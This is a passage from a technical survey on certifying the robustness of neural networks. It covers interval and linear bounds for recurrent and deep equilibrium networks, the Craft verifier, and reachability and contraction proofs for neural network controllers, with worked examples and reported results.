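The number of pixels is the same with four frames as with seven, so the lower rates come from the extra time steps or from differences between the trained networks. The certified rates alone do not show how many of the uncertified images are vulnerable.

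Lin and colleagues attribute DeepPrism's advantage to choosing the upper and lower planes together. However, each term in their objective and each constraint involves only one plane, so choosing them separately would give the same result. The preference for flatter planes is a more likely explanation. The advantage is much smaller on spoken digits, where DeepPrism certified 88 per cent at −90 decibels and 72 per cent at −80, two points more than Prover at each level. On digit images, the advantage shrank considerably when both tools combined several planes per bound.

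More candidate planes can help at larger perturbations. On a two-layer LSTM with four frames and a perturbation of 0.02, DeepPrism certified 20 per cent of images when it divided each product's input rectangle into four triangles, as Prover does. When it used 16 smaller rectangles instead, it certified 64 per cent, and the time rose from 22 to 38 seconds.

*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) starts from *POPQORN*'s bounds and splits neurons whose input intervals contain zero. In each branch, a split ReLU is exact, and a split tanh has tighter linear bounds. The program ranks the neurons by their estimated influence on the output and splits the selected ones in time order, because an early split also tightens the bounds at all later steps.

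They tested networks on CIFAR-10 images, pen strokes of handwritten digits and ordinary digit images. For each of 50 inputs, they raised the perturbation size in steps of 0.001 until *POPQORN*'s bounds failed, then checked whether splitting could certify the input at that size:

| Network | Shorter sequences: recovered | Longer sequences: recovered |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 32 units, CIFAR-10 | 8 steps: 33 of 47 | 32 steps: 17 of 50 |
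| ReLU, 32 units, pen strokes | 30 steps: 24 of 50 | 45 steps: 11 of 50 |
| LSTM, 8 units, digits | 2 steps: 38 of 49 | 7 steps: 15 of 50 |

These numbers are not certified rates at a fixed perturbation, and a recovered input may tolerate a perturbation only 0.001 larger than before. The success rate falls as sequences get longer because the program makes a limited number of splits, while the number of relaxed neurons grows with every step. In an LSTM, each step adds errors from several gates.

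Zhang and Xu compute exact sets for ReLU networks with hybrid zonotopes, in which some symbols can only be −1 or 1. Each unstable ReLU adds one such symbol, which serves the same purpose as the binary variable in a mixed-integer program. The user caps the number of these symbols to limit the number of cases. The program ranks the unstable ReLUs by the area of the triangle around each one's graph and treats only some exactly. Their networks also feed each output back as the next input, as happens when a recurrent network controls a system. The method still depends on interval bounds at every step, since it uses intervals from CROWN to determine which ReLUs are unstable.

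## Interval bounds for deep equilibrium networks

A deep equilibrium network (DEQ) works like a recurrent network that receives the same input at every step and runs until its hidden state stops changing. Only this final state affects the output, so the bounds must enclose every possible final state but don't have to enclose the earlier states. Whether a box can do this depends on the weights and on the formula the program uses to compute each step.

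### Networks defined by an equation

The hidden state z of a DEQ solves

z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b)

where x is the input. A final affine layer computes the output from z. Feed-forward networks are a special case, as Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks*, point out. If z lists the neurons of all layers and W connects each layer only to the next, the equation describes an ordinary network.

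For other weights, the equation may have no solution or several. With a single neuron, z = ReLU(2z + 1) has none, while z = ReLU(2z − 1) has two, 0 and 1. Monotone operator equilibrium networks (monDEQs), which Winston and Kolter introduced in 2020, avoid this by restricting W to the form

W = (1 − m)I − PᵀP + Q − Qᵀ

with m > 0 and any square matrices P and Q.

The equation cannot have two different solutions for the same input. Suppose z and z′ both solve it, and let d = z − z′. Their weighted sums differ by Wd. A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so dᵢ² ≤ dᵢ(Wd)ᵢ for every neuron, and adding these up gives dᵀd ≤ dᵀWd. In dᵀWd, the terms from Q and Qᵀ cancel and the term from −PᵀP is never positive, so dᵀWd ≤ (1 − m)dᵀd. Both inequalities can hold only if d = 0. The restricted form also ensures that a solution exists.

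Computing z by repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation may still fail. Solvers therefore often use a damped step, which moves only part of the way:

z → ReLU((1 − α)z + α(Wz + Ux + b))

For any α with 0 < α ≤ 1, the damped step has the same solutions as the original equation. A positive coordinate stays unchanged only if it equals its weighted sum, and a zero coordinate only if its weighted sum is not positive. For a monDEQ, the step converges if α is small enough.

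### The box equation

Suppose that a program applies IBP to the undamped step again and again. If the lower limits l and upper limits u settle, they satisfy

- l = ReLU(W⁺l + W⁻u + p)
- u = ReLU(W⁺u + W⁻l + q)

Here W⁺ contains the positive entries of W, W⁻ contains the negative ones, and [p, q] is the interval for Ux + b. This pair of equations is a DEQ with twice as many neurons as the original network. *CerDEQ* (Li, Wang and Lin, 2022) calls it the adjoint DEQ. The same methods can solve both networks.

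If ρ(|W|) is below 1, the condition that also keeps boxes bounded in recurrent networks, the box equation has exactly one solution and the iteration converges to it. When all neurons are active and the inputs have radii e, the box has radius

(I + |W| + |W|² + ...)·|U|e

while the true radius is |(I + W + W² + ...)U|e. As in a recurrent network, IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, but the sum stays finite because ρ(|W|) is below 1.

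A monDEQ can have a unique solution for every input even though its boxes grow without limit. Suppose three neurons form a ring, and each receives the next neuron's value with weight 2 and the previous neuron's with weight −2. The resulting W has the monotone form with m = 1 and P = 0. If each entry of Ux + b lies in [0.9, 1.1], a box that starts at the point (1, 1, 1) widens until its lower limits reach zero in the third step. From then on, each step more than doubles every upper limit u, to 2u + 1.1. Damping only slows the growth. With α = 0.1, the upper limits eventually grow by more than 10 per cent per step.

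### A two-neuron example

In an example from Müller and colleagues, W has the rows (−4, −1) and (1, −4), U has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and b is zero. The output is y = z1 − z2, and the network assigns class 1 if y is positive. For the input (0.2, 0.5), the solution is about (0.123, 0.085), so y is 0.038. The task is to prove that the class stays the same when each input can change by up to 0.05.

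Starting from zero, the undamped step alternates between (0.7, 0.3) and (0, 0) and never reaches the solution. With α = 0.1, the damped step converges. Its feedback matrix is 0.9I + 0.1W, with rows (0.5, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.5).

Both neurons stay active in this calculation. The absolute entries in each row of the feedback matrix add up to 0.6, and the inputs add 0.1 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.01 to the radius at each step. The box radius r therefore converges to 0.025, the solution of r = 0.6r + 0.01. Subtracting the two intervals gives a range for y that includes negative values, so the box does not certify the input.

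If a program instead bounds 0.9z and 0.1Wz separately and then adds the intervals, the growth factor is 0.9 + 0.1 × (4 + 1) = 1.4. The box grows by more than 40 per cent per step until the lower limits reach zero, then settles at a size too large to be useful for certification.

| Calculation | z1 | z2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9z and 0.1Wz bounded separately | [0, 0.8] | [0, 1.2] | [−1.2, 0.8] |
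| Merged matrix 0.9I + 0.1W | [0.098, 0.148] | [0.060, 0.110] | [−0.012, 0.088] |
| Exact hull of the hidden states | [0.104, 0.142] | [0.065, 0.104] | [0, 0.077] |
| True range | [0.104, 0.142] | [0.065, 0.104] | [0.015, 0.062] |

The first row also solves the undamped box equation. That equation has a second solution in which both lower limits exceed their upper limits, which is possible because ρ(|W|) is 5. A program that uses a general root-finding method should therefore check the order of the limits before using them.

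Even the exact hull of the hidden states gives a lower bound of 0 for y, so it cannot prove that y is positive. A proof has to use the relation between z1 and z2. Affine arithmetic keeps this relation, and because both neurons are active, its bounds converge to the true range.

### Feedback from a neuron to itself

Merging the matrices helps in this example because each neuron has a negative weight to itself. The weight −4 reduces the neuron's own coefficient from 0.9 to 0.5, while separate bounds raise it to 1.3.

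Jafarpour and colleagues build this cancellation into the box equation. In the equation for a neuron's lower limit, the neuron's weight to itself multiplies that lower limit even if the weight is negative. All other negative weights multiply their neurons' upper limits, as in IBP. The method belongs to the theory of mixed monotone systems, which separates the increasing and decreasing effects of each variable.

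Their condition on W is that some positive numbers ηᵢ exist for which every neuron i satisfies

Wᵢᵢ + Σ |Wᵢⱼ|·ηⱼ/ηᵢ < 1, where j runs over the other neurons

The numbers ηᵢ serve as units of measurement. If the condition holds, the network and its new box equation each have exactly one solution, and a suitably damped iteration converges to it. In the two-neuron example, the left side is −4 + 1 = −3 for both neurons, and the resulting box is the same as with the merged matrix. The method improves on the plain box equation only if some neurons have negative weights to themselves.

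Jafarpour and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-neuron network whose weights to itself are both −1/4. The true ranges in the table follow from solving the network's linear equations, since both neurons are always active:

| Method | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box equation | [0.03, 1.73] | [0, 2.10] |
| Mixed monotone box equation | [0.39, 1.61] | [0.64, 2.03] |
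| True range | [0.64, 1.36] | [0.79, 1.88] |

Jafarpour and colleagues also trained a 100-neuron network on handwritten digits with a stricter version of the condition, in which the left side is at most 0. Computing bounds for all 10,000 test images took 9 seconds with the mixed monotone method and 218 seconds with the plain box equation. The training condition does not guarantee that the plain equation has a unique solution, which may explain why it was slow to solve. They report that they certified significantly more images with their bounds than with the plain box equation or a bound based on the network's overall sensitivity to its inputs.

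### Training for the box equation

Another approach is to restrict W during training so that the plain box equation always has exactly one solution. Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, introduced the IBP-MonDEQ layer, which does this by narrowing the monotone form of W. One sufficient condition is that all eigenvalues of (|W| + |W|ᵀ)/2 are below 1, because the uniqueness argument for monDEQs then applies to the box equation too. They describe the solution as the result of applying IBP to an infinitely deep network, and report certified robustness comparable to that of ordinary networks of similar size.

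CerDEQ, by Li and colleagues, requires |W| to shrink the length of every vector, which is stricter than requiring ρ(|W|) to be below 1. Scaling W down until it meets this condition tends to push many of its singular values close to zero during training. CerDEQ instead replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each update and then divides it by √n, where n is the number of inputs each neuron receives from the hidden state.

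They compared networks on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255. Certified error is 100 per cent minus certified accuracy:

| Network | Passes through the training data | Ordinary error (%) | Certified error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 200 | 51.7 | 65.6 |
| WideResNet | 200 | 52.0 | 65.9 |
| IBP-MonDEQ | 280 | not reported | 66.9 |
| CerDEQ | 200 | 50.3 | 65.0 |

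With only 70 passes, CerDEQ had a larger lead over the convolutional network, with certified error 1.6 percentage points lower. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, Li and colleagues report a relative improvement of almost 20 per cent at the same perturbation size, with certified accuracy rising from 4.6 to 5.6 per cent.

Li and colleagues attribute these results to the equilibrium structure. They show that the bounds of an ordinary network grow rapidly as layers are added, while CerDEQ's level off as the iteration continues. But dividing by √n also makes the feedback very weak. In a fully connected layer with 500 neurons, the length of Wz is at most 4.5 per cent of the length of z, so z is close to the output of a single ordinary layer, ReLU(Ux + b). CerDEQ stacks three equilibrium layers on CIFAR-10, and its tight bounds may be due as much to this small effective depth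 as to the equilibrium structure.

Orthogonal weights alone do not explain the advantage. Equilibrium networks that scaled down W without making the weights orthogonal had a certified error of 68.7 to 69.8 per cent after 70 passes, compared with 67.2 per cent for CerDEQ. But when Li and colleagues made the weights of an ordinary convolutional network orthogonal, its certified error rose from 66.8 to 71.7 per cent.

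### Enclosing all solutions with Craft

Müller and colleagues built a verifier called Craft for monDEQs trained without regard to interval bounds. It applies the solver's step to a set S of hidden states, for all inputs in the box at once, and stops when the new set S′ lies inside S.

S′ then contains the solution for every input in the box. If the ordinary solver starts at a point in S′ for any of these inputs, that point also lies in S, so each step takes the solver to another point in S′. The solver converges to the unique solution, which lies in S′ because S′ includes its own boundary. The argument requires a step that converges on ordinary points, but it works for any kind of set, including boxes and zonotopes.

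Craft can then discard S and apply more steps to S′. A solver step leaves a solution unchanged, so every sound enclosure of the step's output still contains the solution, even if the new set is not inside the previous one. Craft can also change α from one damped step to the next, because the solutions are the same for every α between 0 and 1. It can therefore use one type of step to find a set that contains all the solutions and another to tighten that set.

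In the two-neuron example, starting from the exact solution for the central input gives boxes with radii 0, 0.01, 0.016, 0.0196 and so on. The radii approach 0.025, but each box is larger than the last, so the inclusion check never succeeds. Enlarging the box to a radius of 0.03 makes the check succeed, because the next box has a radius of 0.028. Further steps shrink the radius towards 0.025. Craft also enlarges its sets so that the inclusion check can succeed.

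Program analysers traditionally handle a loop by joining the set from each pass with the earlier ones, so the result also covers intermediate states. Müller and colleagues compared this approach with Craft on a program that computes square roots by repeated correction. For numbers from 16 to 20, the true roots range from 4 to 4.47, and the joined sets gave [3.74, 4.52]. For numbers from 16 to 25, the joined sets gave no finite upper limit, while Craft found a bounded interval after 18 steps.

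### The CH-Zonotope

Craft needs a set that keeps relations between neurons and allows a fast inclusion check. Checking whether one box lies inside another only requires comparing their limits. For zonotopes, the same check is intractable in general, and an earlier approximate check takes time proportional to about p⁶ for p neurons.

The CH-Zonotope combines a tilted box with an upright one. It consists of all points

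a + Aν + diag(b)η

where a is the centre, A is a p × p matrix with an inverse, and diag(b) is a diagonal matrix with the radii b of the upright box. Every entry of ν and η lies in [−1, 1].

At an affine operation, the program converts the axis-aligned box into extra columns of A. At a ReLU, it adds the new errors to b. Before each inclusion check, it brings the older set back to p columns by order reduction with principal components.

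To test whether a new set with centre a′, matrix A′ and box radii b′ fits inside the old one, the program first computes how far b falls short of covering both b′ and the shift of the centre:

d = max(0, |a′ − a| + b′ − b)

The old matrix A has to cover this shortfall as well as the columns of A′. The new set fits if every entry of

|A⁻¹A′|1 + |A⁻¹diag(d)|1

is at most 1, where the final 1 in each term is a vector of ones. The check can miss a set that does fit, but it never accepts one that does not. If A′ has about p columns, it takes time proportional to p³. For 87 neurons, p³ is about 660,000 and p⁶ about 430 billion.

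### Craft on image classifiers

Müller and colleagues removed parts of Craft in turn and tested each version on the first 100 MNIST test images. The network was a monDEQ with 87 hidden neurons, and each pixel could change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, "enclosed" means that Craft found a set containing all the solutions:

| Version | Enclosed | Certified | Average time (seconds) |
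|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100 | 30 | 17.5 |
| Boxes only | 100 | 0 | 0.4 |
| No upright box in the CH-Zonotope | 100 | 30 | 23.2 |
| No enlargement before the check | 50 | 9 | 18.9 |
| Every later set must lie inside the previous one | 100 | 0 | 7.1 |
| No optimization of the ReLU slopes | 100 | 24 | 7.8 |

Boxes converged for every image but were too wide to certify any of them, so convergence is a poor test of whether a bound is useful. The fifth row shows how much the later steps matter, because the first enclosure is usually too loose to prove anything. Without the upright box, Craft certified no fewer images but found enclosures for a narrower range of α. With some solvers and networks, it then found no enclosure.

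Adversarial attacks failed on 75 of the 100 images, including 45 that Craft did not certify but that could be robust. The gap was smaller on a convolutional monDEQ with 648 hidden neurons, where Craft certified 68 of the 80 images on which attacks failed.

The best earlier verifier for monDEQs, SemiSDP, solves an optimization problem over matrices and cannot handle more than 87 hidden neurons. On the 87-neuron network, it certified 24 images at a perturbation of 0.05 and took 600 seconds per image. At 0.01, SemiSDP and Craft both certified nearly every image, but SemiSDP took about 1,400 seconds per image and Craft took 1.4 seconds.

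Craft can also cover a whole input space by splitting it. Müller and colleagues used it on a 100-neuron monDEQ that gives collision-avoidance advice to aircraft, and certified the advice on 82.8 per cent of the relevant region. Most of the uncertified part lay along the boundaries between different pieces of advice.

CerDEQ and IBP-MonDEQ use the type of bound that failed on all 100 images, but their training keeps the box equation tight enough to prove about a third of CIFAR-10 images robust at a perturbation size of 8/255. Müller and colleagues tested Craft on CIFAR-10 only at 2/255, where it certified 29 of 100 images for a convolutional monDEQ, so the two approaches can't be compared directly. As with feed-forward networks, a set that keeps relations between neurons is most useful when the network was not trained for box bounds.

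### Guarantees without boxes

*Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* criticizes interval certificates as conservative and limited to particular kinds of DEQ. It applies randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. This works for any DEQ, but the guarantee is statistical and applies to the vote, not to the original network. Smoothing also requires solving for an equilibrium many times per input, and the paper's main contribution is a way to reduce that work.

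Sato and Iiduka's *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* aims to make the DEQ solver converge faster and more reliably, but does not compute bounds over a set of inputs.

Borisevich (2026), in *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks*, considers networks that can have several solutions. For example, the single-neuron network z = tanh(2z + x) has three solutions when x is 0. The method starts from a known solution and follows it as the input changes gradually, bounding the error of each step. It can continue past a fold, a point where two solutions merge. The update cannot shrink all distances there, so the uniqueness arguments behind the box equation and Craft do not apply.

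Borisevich's method either certifies its result or returns an inconclusive one. The guarantee of a reasonable running time depends on assumptions about the network that must be verified separately. Software has checked the core of the proof. The method tracks one solution along one path of inputs, so it cannot replace a bound over a whole box.

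## Networks that control a system over time

A controller network reads the state of a physical system, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and computes a control signal that changes the next state. A program that bounds the state and the control signal by separate intervals loses the relation between them, and its bounds can then grow without limit even when the system is stable. The loop also includes a model of the physical system, called the plant, which a recurrent network doesn't have, so the program has to combine bounds on the network with bounds on the plant.

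### A stable loop with diverging boxes

Take a plant with one state x and one control signal u:

x_(t+1) = 1.2·x_t + u_t

The controller has two ReLUs and computes u = 0.7·ReLU(−x) − 0.7·ReLU(x), which equals −0.7x for every x. Without control, a deviation from zero grows by 20 per cent per step. With the controller, the state follows x_(t+1) = 0.5·x_t, so the deviation halves at each step.

Let x lie in [−r, r]. IBP bounds both ReLUs by [0, r] and the control signal by [−0.7r, 0.7r], which is its exact range. The plant equation then gives a radius of 1.2r + 0.7r = 1.9r for the next state. This worst case combines x = r with u = 0.7r, but the network outputs 0.7r only at x = −r. Starting from a radius of 1, the box grows to a radius of 613 after ten steps, while the true radius shrinks to 0.001.

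A more precise network verifier doesn't help if it returns only an interval for u, because that interval is already exact. In *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) describe it as well known that directly combining good network verifiers with standard tools for dynamical systems can give overly conservative results.

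### Linear bounds on the controller

The remedy that takes the least computation is to bound the control signal by linear functions of the state. If u = −0.7x ± e, the next state is 0.5x ± e, and the interval's radius goes from r to 0.5r + e at each step. For a fixed e, the radius converges to 2e.

In a ReLU controller, however, e depends on the box. On [−r, r] both neurons are unstable, and Neurify's parallel lines give e = 0.35r. Back-substitution can use other lower lines for the ReLUs, and the choice decides whether the box grows:

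| Bound on the controller | Upper limit of u | Growth per step | Radius after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.7r | 1.9 | 613 |
| Linear, lower line 0 | 0.7r | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Linear, parallel lines | 1.05r | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Linear, lower line z | 1.4r | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| True range | 0.7r | 0.5 | 0.001 |

Among the linear bounds, the one with the tightest interval for u gives the loosest interval for the next state. The lower line z gives the upper bound u ≤ −1.05x + 0.35r. This bound is far too high at x = −r but exact at x = r, where the next state is largest. A program should therefore choose the lines that tighten the bound on the next state, not on the control signal.

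The remedy requires one run of CROWN or a similar method per control step. With parallel lines, it fails if e exceeds 0.5r, because the box then grows.

### Interval reachability in continuous time

Physical systems change continuously, so Jafarpour and colleagues compute the box as a function of time. Each state variable has a lower and an upper limit, and each limit has its own differential equation. For n state variables, the program simulates a single trajectory of a system with 2n variables. At each time, the box contains the reachable set, which is every state the real system can be in at that time.

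A trajectory can leave the box only through one of its faces. The upper limit of a state therefore only has to rise as fast as that state can rise on the upper face. Jafarpour and colleagues compare three ways of bounding the control signal there:

- The global method uses one interval for the control signal over the whole box.
- The hybrid method computes linear bounds once for the whole box, then evaluates them on each face separately.
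- The local method runs CROWN separately on each face.

The scalar loop has a continuous version, dx/dt = 0.2x + u, whose true radius shrinks at the rate 0.5r. On the upper face, where x = r, the hybrid method with parallel lines for the ReLUs gives u ≤ −0.7r + 0.35r = −0.35r, so the computed radius changes at the rate 0.2r − 0.35r = −0.15r. The global method uses u ≤ 1.05r, so its radius grows at the rate 1.25r. The local method is exact because a face in one dimension is a single point.

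Jafarpour and colleagues state that for ReLU networks the local box always lies inside the hybrid box, and the hybrid box inside the global one. Their proof requires that shrinking a box never loosens CROWN's bounds. CROWN's usual rule for choosing the lower line can violate this, as it did in the example network, so the order isn't guaranteed with that rule.

The global and hybrid methods need one CROWN run per integration step. The local method needs one per face, or 2n. (Jafarpour and colleagues count n, but their formulas use a different box for the lower and the upper face of each state.)

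For a linear plant, an improved method adds the plant's and the controller's coefficients for each state before computing bounds, as in merging affine layers.

The main test is a vehicle with four states (two coordinates, heading and speed) that has to reach the origin without hitting a round obstacle. Its controller is a network with two layers of 100 ReLUs, trained to imitate a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans ahead by solving an optimization problem. The starting box was 0.2 wide in each coordinate and 0.02 wide in heading and speed. The hybrid method's boxes were about as small as the local method's and much smaller than the global method's. The hybrid method was also much faster than the local one, so it is the sensible default.

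On a linear quadrotor model with six states, the improved method gave nearly the same sets as an earlier linear-programming method by Everett and colleagues, which took 0.113 seconds on the same computer. The guarantee covers the exact solution of the equations for the boxes' limits, but the experiments solve these equations with ordinary numerical integration, and the boxes do not account for its errors.

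Even perfect bounds on the controller do not remove the wrapping that the plant causes. Many controllers update their signal at fixed intervals and hold it constant in between. If the plant is Moore's oscillator with an exactly known control signal added, the box grows like e^t while the signal is constant. It grows by 10.5 per cent over an interval of 0.1, and by a factor of about 148 over 50 such intervals.

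### Partitioning the state space

If linear bounds are too loose, the next step is to split the box of states. In the scalar loop, suppose a program cuts [−r, r] into k equal pieces and bounds x and u by separate intervals on each piece. The outermost piece then gives an upper bound of (0.5 + 1.4/k)·r on the next state. With two pieces, the box still grows by 20 per cent per step. Three pieces stop the growth, and ten shrink the box to 0.64 times its size at each step.

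These factors assume that the program merges the pieces into one box after each step and then splits that box again. Splitting only once, at the start, works much worse because every piece still grows by a factor of 1.9 per step. Starting with 1,000 pieces gives a radius of about 0.61 after ten steps and takes 10,000 bound computations, one per piece per step. Splitting into ten pieces at every step gives a radius of about 0.012 after ten steps and takes 100 computations.

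Jafarpour and colleagues also split again at every control step. Because CROWN takes more time than integrating the equations for the limits, their algorithm runs CROWN on a few large pieces and divides each into smaller pieces that share its linear bounds. For the vehicle, they compared the three methods with 16 large pieces, enough to cut each of the four states once.

Linear bounds hold only on the box for which CROWN computed them. As printed, the algorithm computes them on the box at the start of a control step and uses them until the next step begins. If the controller reacts continuously, a program should instead compute them on a box that covers all states reached during the step.

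Splitting the range of each of n state variables into k pieces produces kⁿ boxes, and re-splitting repeats that work at every step. Merging the pieces into one box also brings back the wrapping effect, because their union may be a tilted set. If doubling the number of pieces hardly changes the widths, partitioning has failed, because the remaining excess comes from the shape of the box.

### A change of coordinates

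Consider an object with position p and velocity v whose acceleration is the control signal, and a controller that computes exactly u = −2p − 3v. The closed loop is

dp/dt = v and dv/dt = −2p − 3v

Deviations shrink, with rates of 1 and 2 along two different directions. Starting from a radius of 1 for both states, the computed position has these radii at time 10:

| Method | Long-run growth rate | Radius of the position |
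|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals for state and control | 3.56 | 10¹⁵ |
| Exact linear formula for the controller | 0.56 | 304 |
| The same formula, in the coordinates 2p + v and p + v | −1 | 0.00014 |
| True range | −1 | 0.00014 |

The box in the second row still diverges, even though its calculation keeps the whole relation between state and control. It would grow at the same rate of 0.56 even with an infinitely fine partition, if the pieces were merged after every short time step. The new coordinates, 2p + v and p + v, remove the wrapping because each evolves independently. Their derivatives are −(2p + v) and −2(p + v).

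The change adds almost no computation but loosens the first box. The starting square has radii of 3 and 2 in the new coordinates, and converting these back gives the position a radius of 3 + 2 = 5 instead of 1. By time 1, the new bound is already tighter, at 1.37 compared with 1.94. A program can run both calculations and intersect the results.

A fixed change of coordinates can fail when the system oscillates. Suppose deviations in two dimensions decay at a rate a while they oscillate with angular frequency ω. In the best coordinates, the radius of the box changes at the rate ω − a, so if ω is larger than a, the box diverges in every fixed set of coordinates. A program can detect this before it computes any reachable sets by writing the closed-loop matrix in the new coordinates, replacing the off-diagonal entries with their absolute values, and checking whether any eigenvalue of the resulting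 matrix has a positive real part.

A real network's slopes also differ from one region to another, so coordinates that suit one region may not suit the next. The coordinates then have to change as the state moves, as they do in the QR method.

### Relations carried across steps

Zonotopes do not require a choice of coordinates. If the program substitutes the controller's affine form into the plant equation, contributions such as 1.2x and −0.7x partly cancel, leaving 0.5x, and the noise symbols preserve the relation between position and velocity for all later steps. For a linear plant and a controller whose neurons are all stable, the result is exact whether or not the system oscillates. In the scalar loop, carrying the symbols gives no tighter result than linear bounds with parallel lines, because a one-dimensional set is always an interval.

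Every unstable ReLU adds a symbol at every control step. The vehicle's controller has 200 ReLUs, so 20 control steps could add 4,000 symbols. Order reduction limits that number but wraps the part it discards. For nonlinear plant dynamics, Taylor models with symbolic remainders, as in POLAR, play the same role. Failure shows up as a reduced part or a remainder that grows by a steady factor at each step while the rest of the set shrinks.

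Zhang and Xu carry hybrid zonotopes through a loop in which recurrent networks model both the plant and the controller, without approximating the ReLUs. In such a network, a layer combines its own previous state with the current output of the layer below. Both depend on the same initial state, so treating their sets as independent would repeat the dependency problem. The method makes the two sets share their symbols and constraints, so it combines only values that come from the same initial state.

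It also stores the initial state together with the state at step t. A program can restrict the initial states to a starting set to find where the system can go, or restrict the states at step t to an unsafe set to find all initial states that lead there.

Each unstable ReLU adds four continuous symbols, one two-valued symbol and three constraints. Zhang and Xu tested the method on two carts connected by springs and dampers, with a four-unit network for the carts and an eight-unit network for the controller. Up to the fifth step, nine ReLUs were unstable. The initial set was a four-dimensional box, so the exact set then has 40 continuous symbols, 9 two-valued symbols and 27 constraints. Capping the number of two-valued symbols at two reduces the possible on-off patterns from 512 to 4 but makes the resulting sets larger.

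Checking whether a hybrid zonotope intersects an unsafe set requires solving a mixed-integer program at every time step. The method stops working when these programs take too long to solve, or when limiting the number of two-valued symbols to make them solvable makes the sets too large. In the cart example, the results are exact only for the trained model of the carts, so a guarantee for the carts themselves would also need a bound on the model's error.

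Developers compare verification tools each year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition with a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP25 category report* (Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2025 round, in which five tools worked on 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, July 2026) covers the latest round. Coogan and Harapanahalli, who helped develop the interval method above, co-wrote both reports.

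### Several steps as one function

A program can also postpone enclosing the state in a box by treating several control steps as a single function. For a linear plant, m steps form a feed-forward network with m copies of the controller, joined by skip connections that carry the state. Back-substitution can run through all m steps before it computes an interval.

In the earlier recurrent example, each step turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 0.8 times its length. Boxing the state after every step makes the bounds 1.28 times as wide over two steps. Two steps together turn the square by 90 degrees, which leaves it aligned with the axes, so bounding them as one function makes the bounds only 0.64 times as wide. Boxing the state only at every second step is therefore enough to make the bounds shrink. Checking safety still requires bounds at the intermediate steps, but the later bounds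 don't depend on them.

Because CROWN's running time is quadratic in the number of layers, a block of m steps takes about m times as long per step as a one-step block. Longer blocks also contain more unstable ReLUs, whose relaxation errors add up. If doubling the length of a block no longer narrows the box at its end, these errors are the main problem, and splitting ReLUs is more useful than lengthening the block. If the plant is nonlinear, its own operations, such as taking the sine of a heading angle, also need linear bounds.

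### Proofs of contraction

All the remedies so far follow a set of states through time. A contraction proof instead shows that any two trajectories approach each other. It uses interval bounds once for each region of the state space, so their excess width cannot accumulate over time. One simulated trajectory then shows where the neighbouring ones go.

The choice of distance matters. In the loop with position and velocity, the ordinary distance between two trajectories can grow at first. Measured in the coordinates 2p + v and p + v, it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t). More generally, a symmetric matrix M(x) with positive eigenvalues defines the distance near each state x. Trajectories approach each other at rate c if the matrix

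A(x) = M(x)J(x) + J(x)ᵀM(x) + Ṁ(x) + 2cM(x)

never has a positive eigenvalue. Here J is the Jacobian of the closed loop, and Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the motion. J adds the derivatives of the plant and the controller, so the controller's effect can cancel the plant's.

Davydov trains one network as the controller and another to produce M. Interval arithmetic bounds every entry of A(x) over each box of states x. The program then builds a single matrix from these bounds, using the upper bound for each diagonal entry and the largest absolute value for each of the others. If this matrix has no positive eigenvalue, then A(x) has none for any x in the box.

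Davydov started training with a tiny region around an inverted pendulum's upright position and enlarged it whenever every box passed. After 20,000 passes, the region covered angles of up to 160 degrees from upright and angular velocities of up to 5.33 radians per second. The analysis sets c to zero for simplicity, so it shows that distances do not grow but gives no rate at which they shrink.

The test can fail even when the matrix is known exactly. A 3 × 3 matrix whose entries are all −1 has no positive eigenvalue, but replacing its off-diagonal entries with their absolute values produces an eigenvalue of 1. Smaller boxes do not help here, because the failure comes from taking absolute values.

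Harapanahalli and colleagues replace this test with an exact one. Checking an n × n interval matrix directly would require trying every combination of the entries' limits, which is more than 10³⁰ cases for n = 10. They use a theorem by Rohn that reduces the number to 2ⁿ, or 1,024. The largest eigenvalue is the maximum of vᵀAv over vectors v of length 1. The signs of v's entries determine which limit of each matrix entry makes vᵀAv largest, so it is enough to check one matrix per sign pattern.

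They also reduce the dependency problem by factoring M as ΘᵀΘ, plus a small fixed term, and rearranging the contraction condition. In their example with one state, Θ lies in [0.5, 1], its rate of change D in [−2, −1.5] and J in [−1, 1], with c = 0.5. Interval arithmetic on the usual form, a sum of five products, gives [−5.75, 1.5]. The factored form 2Θ(D + Θ(J + c)) gives the exact range, [−5, 0], which proves contraction.

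Their quadrotor has ten states. The verified region spans 20 metres in position and 10 metres per second in velocity in each direction, with roll and pitch angles of up to 22.5 degrees. They divided only the roll and pitch ranges, into ten parts each, so 100 boxes were enough. The rate is c = 0.1 per second, but their limits on M loosen the bound on the ordinary distance by a factor of up to about seven, so it takes about 20 seconds before the guarantee implies that this distance is smaller than at the start.

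ReLU controllers are poorly suited to these proofs. In the scalar loop, the controller's true slope is always −0.7, but on any box that contains zero, both neurons are unstable, so interval arithmetic bounds the slope by [−1.4, 0]. Adding the plant's 0.2 gives [−1.2, 0.2], so the proof fails however small the box is. Davydov uses softplus, whose slope changes smoothly.

A contraction proof requires bounding Jacobians and training or finding a suitable M, and the computation needed for the exact test doubles with each additional state. If that test keeps failing on ever smaller boxes for a smooth network, the controller or M has to change, because the interval bounds are no longer the obstacle.

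A successful proof covers two trajectories only while they and the shortest path between them stay inside the verified region. In the quadrotor tests, some trajectories left the region and later returned. The controller worked well outside the region, but the proof does not cover that part of the motion. A complete safety argument therefore also has to show that the state stays inside the region.
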